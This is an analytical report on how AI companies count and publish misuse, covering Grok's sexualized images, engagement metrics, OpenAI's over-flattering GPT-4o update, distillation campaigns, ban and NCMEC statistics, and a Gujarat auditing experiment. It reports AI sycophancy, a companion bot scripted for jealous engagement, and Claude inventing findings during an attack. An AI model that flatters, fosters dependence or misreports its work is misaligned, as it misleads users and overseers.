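Harm and engagement overlap most closely in companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend or lover. According to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, Musk promoted a metric at xAI called "user active seconds" to track how long people spent talking to the company's chatbot, Grok. The instructions for Ani, a Grok companion drawn as an anime character, told it to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Someone who neglected their friends to talk to Ani would raise the metric, and so would someone who simply enjoyed it, so xAI would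 need another measure to tell them apart.

### Grok's sexualized images

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, the social network it owned. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter an image, and Grok posted the result publicly. Users began asking it to undress women and children in photos. Requests surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

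Because the images were public, outsiders could sample them. The New York Times ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized images of men, women or children, which implies about 3 million over 11 days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Women made up 81% of that group, or about 43% of all the images it covered, close to the Times's figure.

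The Center's sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample had so few cases, sampling error alone means the true total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Sampling error matters much less for the estimate of 3 million, where the main uncertainty is the definition of a sexualized image. The Center counted images of anyone in revealing clothing, such as underwear or swimwear, which could include pictures that people had requested of themselves.

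A narrower definition gives a far lower number. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. Copyleaks, which detects AI-made content, looked for nonconsensual images and found about one a minute on December 31 in the images it observed, Indicator reported. Oh's rate is more than 100 times higher. Some of the difference must be growth, since the surge had only just begun on December 31. Copyleaks also called its estimate conservative and may have seen only part of what Grok posted.

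None of the larger estimates separately counts images of people made without their consent, and none includes what users made privately in Grok's own app and on its website. xAI was better placed to count both because it ran the service and received the requests.

Usage grew during the same weeks. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Grok's daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January. Its share of daily US chatbot-app users rose from 12.0% in December to 15.2% in January.

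The images may not have caused all of this growth. Grok's share had been only 1.6% a year earlier, so it was already growing fast, and Musk was also promoting a new model. But Social Media Today reported that downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, after X restricted the tool. One would expect this drop if the images had drawn many of the new users, although interest in a heavily publicized app often fades anyway.

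### From free access to paid access

X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on January 8, and the number of images fell sharply. The limit also gave people who wanted such images a reason to subscribe. The Nation (2026) noted that X was now selling the tool as part of an $8 monthly subscription, and quoted a British activist who called this "the monetization of abuse". The following week, X said it would stop everyone, paying or not, from using Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

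X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement doesn't contradict the Center's estimate, which counted sexualized images of children whether or not they were naked. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images, and that xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. With so few people, xAI may not have had an internal misuse figure to hide.

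The extra downloads probably earned little directly. Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* puts Grok's revenue after app-store fees at $0.89 per download. At that rate, January's downloads were worth about $10 million more than April's. But growth can still be worth a lot to a company about to sell shares. SpaceX acquired xAI in February and went public in June, when an analyst attributed 71% of its value to AI (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Top analyst*).

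Grok's permissive rules also make misuse harder to count. Two recent xAI employees estimated that well over half of Grok's traffic involved pornography, sexual role-play or other adult content, according to a report in The Information quoted by Gruber (2026). Much of this may be legal and within the rules, so xAI can't count all sexual content as misuse. It must work out whether an image shows a real person who did not consent. Herald Business reported that users also sent some of these requests to Grok's coding model, apparently because it was cheaper. If xAI classified usage by product, it would count those requests as coding.

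### Flattery and return visits at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The new version had done well in trials with users, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

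The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in those trials had been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. It also reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had circulated a goal in October of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had written in August that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks and wanted people to leave having done what they came to do. In the same statement, it said it looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful.

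Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them or that they depend on. An engineer who used return visits to choose between two versions could pick the more flattering one without intending to. OpenAI would then need a separate measure of the harm, such as its estimate of users' emotional attachment.

OpenAI has sometimes given up engagement. It withdrew an update that had tested well, and in February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, although some users grieved for the model. It was also planning an "Adult Mode" for sexual conversations at the time. Kantrowitz reported that OpenAI had fired a policy executive who opposed the plan, though the company said this was not the reason. By late March, AI companies were backing away from such content, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

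### Copying a model through fraudulent accounts

Customers can also harm an AI company by misusing its models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. The technique has legitimate uses, but many AI companies forbid customers to copy their models this way. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

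Anthropic earned revenue from any of those accounts that were paid for. At a hypothetical price of 2 cents per exchange, the total would be $320,000. If the accounts used free credits or stolen cards, Anthropic may not have received or kept that money. Its possible loss is much larger, because a rival that copies Claude's abilities can sell them without paying to develop them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says this kind of copying does not typically endanger ordinary users and mainly puts developers and service providers at risk.

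A company therefore has good reason to look hard for copying, and may overcount it. Google inferred the purpose of the 100,000 prompts partly from the breadth of the questions, but a customer testing Gemini for a large multilingual business might also ask a broad range. Companies can also use the number of copying attempts for political purposes. Anthropic cited its case in support of limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

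### The costs of tolerating misuse

AI companies keep only part of the revenue from misuse, because they have to pay for the computing it uses. Sacra estimates that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion in 2025 on inference, the computing needed to answer users, and had a gross margin of 33%. At that margin, a fraudster who spends $1,000 brings in about $330 in gross profit. If a scandal drove away one business customer that spends $1 million a year, the company would lose as much gross profit each year as it makes from 1,000 such fraudsters.

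OpenAI may once have spent more on inference than it earned. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, published by Where's Your Ed At, cites leaked figures that put inference costs at $748 million in the second quarter of 2024, against implied revenue of at least $548 million. A company in that position has a financial reason to remove abusive free users, who add to its costs and pay nothing.

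Lawsuits and regulators can cost companies more than either. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations into Grok, X or xAI over the sexualized images. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX warned investors such inquiries could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past".

These costs give a company reasons to reduce misuse, but not always to publish how much occurs. A business customer choosing between two AI companies may prefer the one with the lower figure, even if the other found more misuse only because it looked harder. An internal estimate may help a plaintiff show that the company knew about the harm. A company can therefore spend heavily on preventing misuse and still prefer not to measure what it missed. Computing costs are an exception, because a company needs a fairly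 accurate count of abusive free accounts to know how much it could save by closing them.

### When dramatic misuse helps a company

A report about a serious attack can make an AI model look powerful. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical details they needed to check its account, such as the attackers' malware or internet addresses. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people who wanted "regulatory capture" were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate openly available models out of existence. Meta released such models, so it had an interest in the argument too.

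The research firm Forrester takes a more favorable view of AI companies' misuse reports in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*. It warns security teams against dismissing the reports, because only the AI companies can see the misuse they describe. But it also writes, "It is marketing, and we can't forget that," explaining that the reports are meant to show business customers that a company can detect and stop attacks, and that they also support the company's claim to regulate itself.

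Anthropic has defended publishing such reports by saying it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use. In its November report, it acknowledged that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Those details are poor advertising, but Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers had used were also crucial for defense, which is a reason to buy Claude.

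In its September 2026 report, Anthropic answers part of the criticism by naming malware and a web domain that attackers used. It also acknowledges that the cases are the most notable it found, not typical misuse. It adds that none of them involved its most advanced models, apart from one case of copying. That may be true, but Anthropic sells those models and would want customers to believe it.

A company can exaggerate the severity of misuse and understate its frequency at the same time. For example, it could describe one spying campaign in detail but publish no estimate of how many of its users commit fraud. The directions of bias in the table are inferred from the incentives, since nobody has measured the errors.

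| Type of harm | Effect on revenue | Likely bias in the company's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by a flat-rate subscriber | Each conversation adds cost, but the subscription adds revenue | Too low |
| Fraud by a customer who pays for each request | Adds revenue | Too low |
| Use of a stolen API key | Adds revenue if the customer pays the bill | Too low until customers complain |
| Abuse through free accounts | Adds cost but can raise user counts | Unclear |
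| Scam ads in a chatbot | Adds revenue | Too low |
| Sexualized images made without consent | Can raise usage and subscriptions, but risks lawsuits and bans | Too low |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Can raise time spent and keep subscribers | Too low |
| Copying a model | Adds some sales but helps a rival | Too high |
| State-sponsored hacking | Adds little revenue but can advertise the model's power | Severity too high, frequency unclear |

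## What AI companies publish about misuse

AI companies publish counts of banned accounts, reports on individual cases, totals of the child sexual abuse material they have found, and reports that EU law requires. These all describe what a company noticed or acted on. OpenAI has estimated how common signs of mental distress are among ChatGPT users, but distress is not misuse. No leading AI company appears to publish the share of its chatbot's users or conversations involved in fraud, hacking or other misuse.

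### Banned accounts

Anthropic publishes its ban figures every six months on its Transparency Hub. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and, in August 2025, 690,000 for the first half of 2025. It reported 1.45 million in its January 2026 update and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last column of the table is calculated from the rounded figures.

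| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's account bans fell by 37%, doubled, and then rose almost eightfold. Anthropic doesn't explain any of these changes, group the bans by the rule broken, or say how many accounts Claude has in total.

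In its first two updates, Anthropic cited only its Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses of Claude, as grounds for a ban. Since January 2026, it has also cited its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The total number of bans can therefore include people who use Claude harmlessly from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic may have banned such people before without mentioning it, so the effect of the new wording is unclear.

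Ordinary growth could account for a lot of the rise too. Suppose the number of people using Claude doubled, Anthropic's detectors went from catching 40% of the accounts misusing it to catching 80%, and each banned person opened two accounts instead of one. Bans would rise eightfold even if the share of people misusing Claude stayed the same. One operation can also open many accounts. By Anthropic's count, the three Chinese companies it accused of copying Claude had about 24,000 between them.

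The share of appeals that succeeded tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have begun to ban people on weaker grounds, which would help explain the extra bans, or it may have become more generous in deciding appeals.

The number of overturned bans doesn't show how many bans were wrong, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in 2026. Dividing the 42,000 overturned bans by the total of 11.4 million gives an error rate of 0.4%, but this assumes that every ban without an appeal was correct. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since an honest user has more reason to appeal than a scammer who has other accounts. Anthropic decides the appeals itself, and the hub names no outside body that checks any of these numbers.

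OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page covers government requests for user data and the company's reports of child abuse material, but it gives no total for bans. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for non-content data such as account details, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. Google says that it disables malicious Gemini accounts but doesn't say how many.

### Case reports

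In a case report, a company describes how particular people misused its models and how it stopped them. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, not typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is, and a count of them would measure only how many Anthropic decided to write up.

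The report's figures describe the damage in each case. One group of hackers, whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Such figures help readers judge what a capable group can do with Claude, but not how many such groups there are.

Outsiders can check some of what AI companies publish about misuse. Anthropic describes hackers who tampered with hotel WiFi to infect guests' devices, and notes that Microsoft published a report on this method in July 2026. Microsoft's report makes it more credible that the attacks took place. Claude's part in them is harder to confirm, because Anthropic holds the records of what the hackers asked Claude for.

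OpenAI counts in "clusters" of accounts, and a cluster could be three accounts or three thousand. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes seven operations, including a fake dating agency that probably operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer over the fake agency.

OpenAI thought the agency was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Its main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, such as daily reports that assigned each target a "kill" value. OpenAI says it could not verify the scammers' claims, and workers writing reports for their supervisors had some reason to exaggerate. There is better outside evidence for another operation in the same report, in which scammers posed as law firms that recover stolen money, because the FBI had issued public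 warnings about it.

OpenAI's later reports are narrower. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes two clusters that probably originated in China, one of which posted comments blaming AI data centers for higher electricity prices. In October, OpenAI described a Russian operation in Latin America and a set of fake Iranian journalists (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI limited the June report to one theme, so the drop from seven operations to two in each later report doesn't mean that misuse of ChatGPT fell.

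Google's reports mix misuse of its own model with misuse of other companies' models. For its May 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's security firm, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a newer edition as covering "Gemini and other non-Google tools". Adding up Google's cases therefore doesn't give a figure for Gemini. But including evidence from victims can expose attacks that an AI company's own detectors missed.

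### Percentages of banned accounts

Anthropic has also published percentages that are easy to misread. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalog of attackers' techniques), and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

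Of the 832 accounts examined, 67% had used Claude to develop malware and 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Only 6.5% had used Claude for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to another inside a victim's network. These percentages don't show how common each activity is among all Claude users, or even among everyone who uses Claude for hacking.

Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about their activities to identify the techniques, so they are not a random sample of banned accounts either. Someone who asked for one piece of malware and left was probably less likely to be included than someone who worked with Claude for weeks. The sample may also overstate the share of Claude Code, if long programming sessions leave fuller records than short chats. By comparison, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the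 second half of 2025 alone, though most of those bans may have had nothing to do with hacking.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The share can also rise when the number of dangerous attackers stays the same, if investigators write up fewer minor cases. In a hypothetical example, Anthropic's investigators write up 400 accounts in the first half, of which 134 are medium risk or higher. In the second half they find the same 134 but spend less time on minor cases, writing up 105 instead of 266. This alone would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%.

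Guru and colleagues also cite a change in the accounts' activity. Searching a victim's system for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing tools and malware became less common. This fits their interpretation, since attackers do the first two after breaking in, but it isn't independent support because it comes from the same selected accounts. The risk score is also partly based on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could change the score.

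Anthropic's first key finding is that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be right, but percentages from a selected sample of accounts can't establish it. Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, which gave them a wider audience, but including them is not an audit of how Anthropic chose the accounts.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

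Unlike the ban counts and case reports, OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are percentages of all weekly users or all messages. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Gizmodo used OpenAI's figure of about 18 billion messages a week. The table uses both totals to convert the percentages for all three of OpenAI's categories into numbers of users and messages.

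| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The groups add up to 2.96 million people, but OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of sign. The actual number of people could be as low as 1.2 million if the groups overlap completely.

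The smallest share, the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, could have been rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%. Even if OpenAI had detected these messages perfectly, they could number between 0.9 million and 2.7 million.

OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of its detection. It called the estimates an "initial analysis", said that such conversations are hard to detect, and warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods and users changed. It also said it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It didn't publish the system's error rates, but if the system wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, 400,000 of the estimated 560,000 would be false positives.

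OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of undesirable responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, compared with the version from August 15. OpenAI didn't give the rate before or after the update, so it could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, for example, or from 1% to 0.35%. The difference is large when more than a million users have such conversations each week.

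On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's new model gave acceptable responses 91% of the time. OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It would therefore be wrong to apply the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people and conclude that 108,000 of them got a bad response each week.

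More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. Some wrote ideal answers or gave advice, and psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from new and old models. These reviewers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. Their review is a meaningful outside check on how OpenAI defines a good response, but OpenAI doesn't say that any of the clinicians checked the prevalence estimates.

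The estimates are now more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be directly comparable.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

When US companies become aware of child sexual abuse material, they must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to police. A company that searches harder will therefore usually file more reports.

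OpenAI filed 947 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The number of reports rose 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The average fell from more than three pieces per report to about one, so part of the increase in reports may come from how OpenAI grouped content into them. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026.

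OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or one image, and that it files supplements when it has more information about a severe case, so its report figures don't show the number of offenders. The content figure also includes requests for abuse material, so an attempt that ChatGPT refused can add to the total.

Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, then 613 and 5,005 in the next two half-years. For the first half of 2026 it counted reports instead of pieces of content, and gave a total of 15,079. At first it used only hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. By January 2026 it also listed classifiers, which can find images that nobody has catalogued. Anthropic still attributes most of the 2026 reports (12,614) to hash matching, and 2,018 to the classifier for new material. Another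 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. The hub doesn't account for the remaining 254.

Amazon's reports show how much one company's scanning can raise a national total. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. Six months later Bloomberg found out what Amazon's reports contained, and Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, wrote to NCMEC. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for known abuse images. According to Amazon, none of the material it reported was AI-generated.

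Many of the reports may not have concerned abuse material. Amazon said it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn it had learned of this only the week before. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon defended itself by saying it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would contain too little information to act on because the data came from third parties.

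NCMEC's form made the confusion worse because companies ticked the same "Generative AI" checkbox for AI-made images, text prompts and old photographs in training data. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later broke down the 1.5 million AI-related reports the organization received in 2025. The figures in the breakdown are minimums and add up to about 1.43 million.

| What the reports concerned | Reports |
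|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering abuse material with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from images and prompts | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in other training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
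| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

About 182,000 reports, or about an eighth of the total, involve users altering, generating, trying to generate or possessing such material. That count excludes Amazon's reports and the unclear ones.

Pfefferkorn points out that the episode made Amazon's AI products look unusually prone to producing abuse material, although Amazon was trying to keep such material out of its models. A company that had never scanned its training data would have looked better.

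NCMEC provides an outside check, because it receives the companies' reports and can judge their quality. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* names 12 companies for which more than half of the reports lacked the information needed to locate the offense. They include Amazon's AI division, xAI and Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. NCMEC says that Amazon's and xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026. But it can assess only what companies send, so it can't identify what they missed.

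### Reports under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, requires companies to publish what they did about illegal content and breaches of their terms. Companies must fill in standard tables, but the tables cover different things, which makes them harder to compare. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers all of 2025 and lists ChatGPT, its search feature, custom versions of ChatGPT, a developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. It omits the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

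Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the period from May 2025 and includes only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law. Anthropic says the standard tables don't always suit a service like Claude. The figures also include web addresses that an outside search provider blocked on Anthropic's instructions, which is a different activity from banning someone who used Claude for fraud.

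OpenAI's counting rules can mislead people who read the tables without the cover letter. If OpenAI hides a piece of content and closes the account behind it, it counts two actions. It counts warnings to users as suspensions, so a reported rise in suspensions could consist entirely of warnings. It reports the time it takes to act on a category of complaint as the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many complaints each subcategory contains. If a category had two subcategories, one with 1,000 complaints that took an hour each and one with a single complaint that took 100 hours, OpenAI would report 50.5 hours, even though all but one of the complaints took an hour.

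Like the ban totals, these are enforcement counts. The law standardizes their format, but neither company's overview mentions an outside audit of the numbers.

### Comparing the companies

The last column of the table lists figures that the companies do not appear to publish, at least regularly.

| Company | Publishes | Apparently does not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans and appeals, NCMEC reports, cases, EU report | Total accounts, bans by rule, prevalence of misuse |
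| OpenAI | NCMEC reports, cases, EU report, estimates of users in distress | Total bans, prevalence of misuse, error rates |
| Google | Cases, NCMEC reports for the whole company | Gemini accounts disabled, AI-related share of NCMEC reports |
| Meta | Removals and prevalence for Facebook and Instagram | Separate misuse figures for its AI models |
| xAI | No regular figures known for Grok | Bans, prevalence of misuse |
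| DeepSeek | No regular figures known | Bans, prevalence of misuse |

Ranking these companies by the misuse they report would be misleading. It would put Anthropic near the bottom, with its 11.4 million bans, and DeepSeek at the top. Even comparing a single figure can mislead. OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports to NCMEC as Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but the two have different products and different numbers of users, and neither publishes how much material it misses. US law doesn't require DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to file these reports, though foreign companies can register voluntarily.

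Some misuse doesn't appear in any company's figures, because people can download certain models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do. In its February report, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and OpenAI later banned the account. The user's status reports suggested the campaign went ahead anyway, as part of a wider effort that used locally run models, especially Chinese ones.

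## Auditors chosen and paid by the company, and an experiment that changed both

A company can hire an outside auditor to check its figures, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. An experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how lenient auditors of factory pollution were and what they did when the factories no longer chose or paid them.

### The old system in Gujarat

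In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering heavily polluting plants to have outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds studies of development programs and helped pay for the experiment.) Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

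The court had tried to keep the auditors honest. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and the board could bar auditors who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Their 2013 paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describes the experiment.

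Audit prices were so low that some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), and some reportedly paid as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out.

### Four changes at half the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

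- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots, typically about ten days later. These repeat measurements are called backchecks.
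- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise visits to plants still audited under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues used these results to find out how accurate ordinary audits were, and did not pass them to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

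### What the backchecks found

The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of it. The backchecks showed only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

The backchecks also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than properly measuring a low one. If so, many of the reported numbers were weak evidence of how much a plant polluted, whether it was clean or dirty.

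The next table covers all the pollutants in the study. The percentages are calculated from the published results and rounded.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, then, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%. The 29% is a net figure, so the share of false passes was higher if auditors also reported a few clean readings as violations.

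The new rules didn't end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band below the limit for smoke particles, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported levels 0.30 standard deviations below the backchecks, and the new rules removed about 70% of that gap. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much readings typically vary.)

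### The same auditor under both systems

Honest auditors might have been more willing to work under the new rules, which would have made the rules look more effective than they were. To account for this, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. They compared each firm's reports for its assigned plants with its reports for the plants that had hired it.

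The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it had been assigned to the plant than when the plant had hired it. Its skill, equipment and general honesty were presumably much the same on both jobs. The comparison is also evidence against the idea that auditors became more honest simply because they were better off, since the extra income would have improved their work on both jobs.

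When Duflo and colleagues repeated the comparison using the gap between each audit reading and its backcheck, the effect was in the same direction but somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant. This estimate was less precise because far fewer readings had a matching backcheck.

### Which of the four parts worked

We can't tell from the experiment which change made the difference, because every plant under the new rules got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee can still invent the readings if nobody checks the work. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency still brings in business if plants choose their own auditors.

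The accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Auditors under the new rules already reported higher pollution than the others in the first year, when all of them earned the same fee. When the accuracy pay began, the levels they reported jumped by another 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump at the other plants. The timing suggests that the pay helped, though something else could have changed at the same time.

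Money from that year's audits can't be the whole explanation, though. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, while the highest pay was only 17,500 rupees above the lowest. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit would have made more by inventing the readings and accepting the lowest rate. Auditors may also have worried about losing future work, even though the researchers had announced no such penalty.

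### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

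The result also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were far above average.

The dirtiest plants cleaned up the most, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator enforced the limit, which made an honest report most dangerous to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

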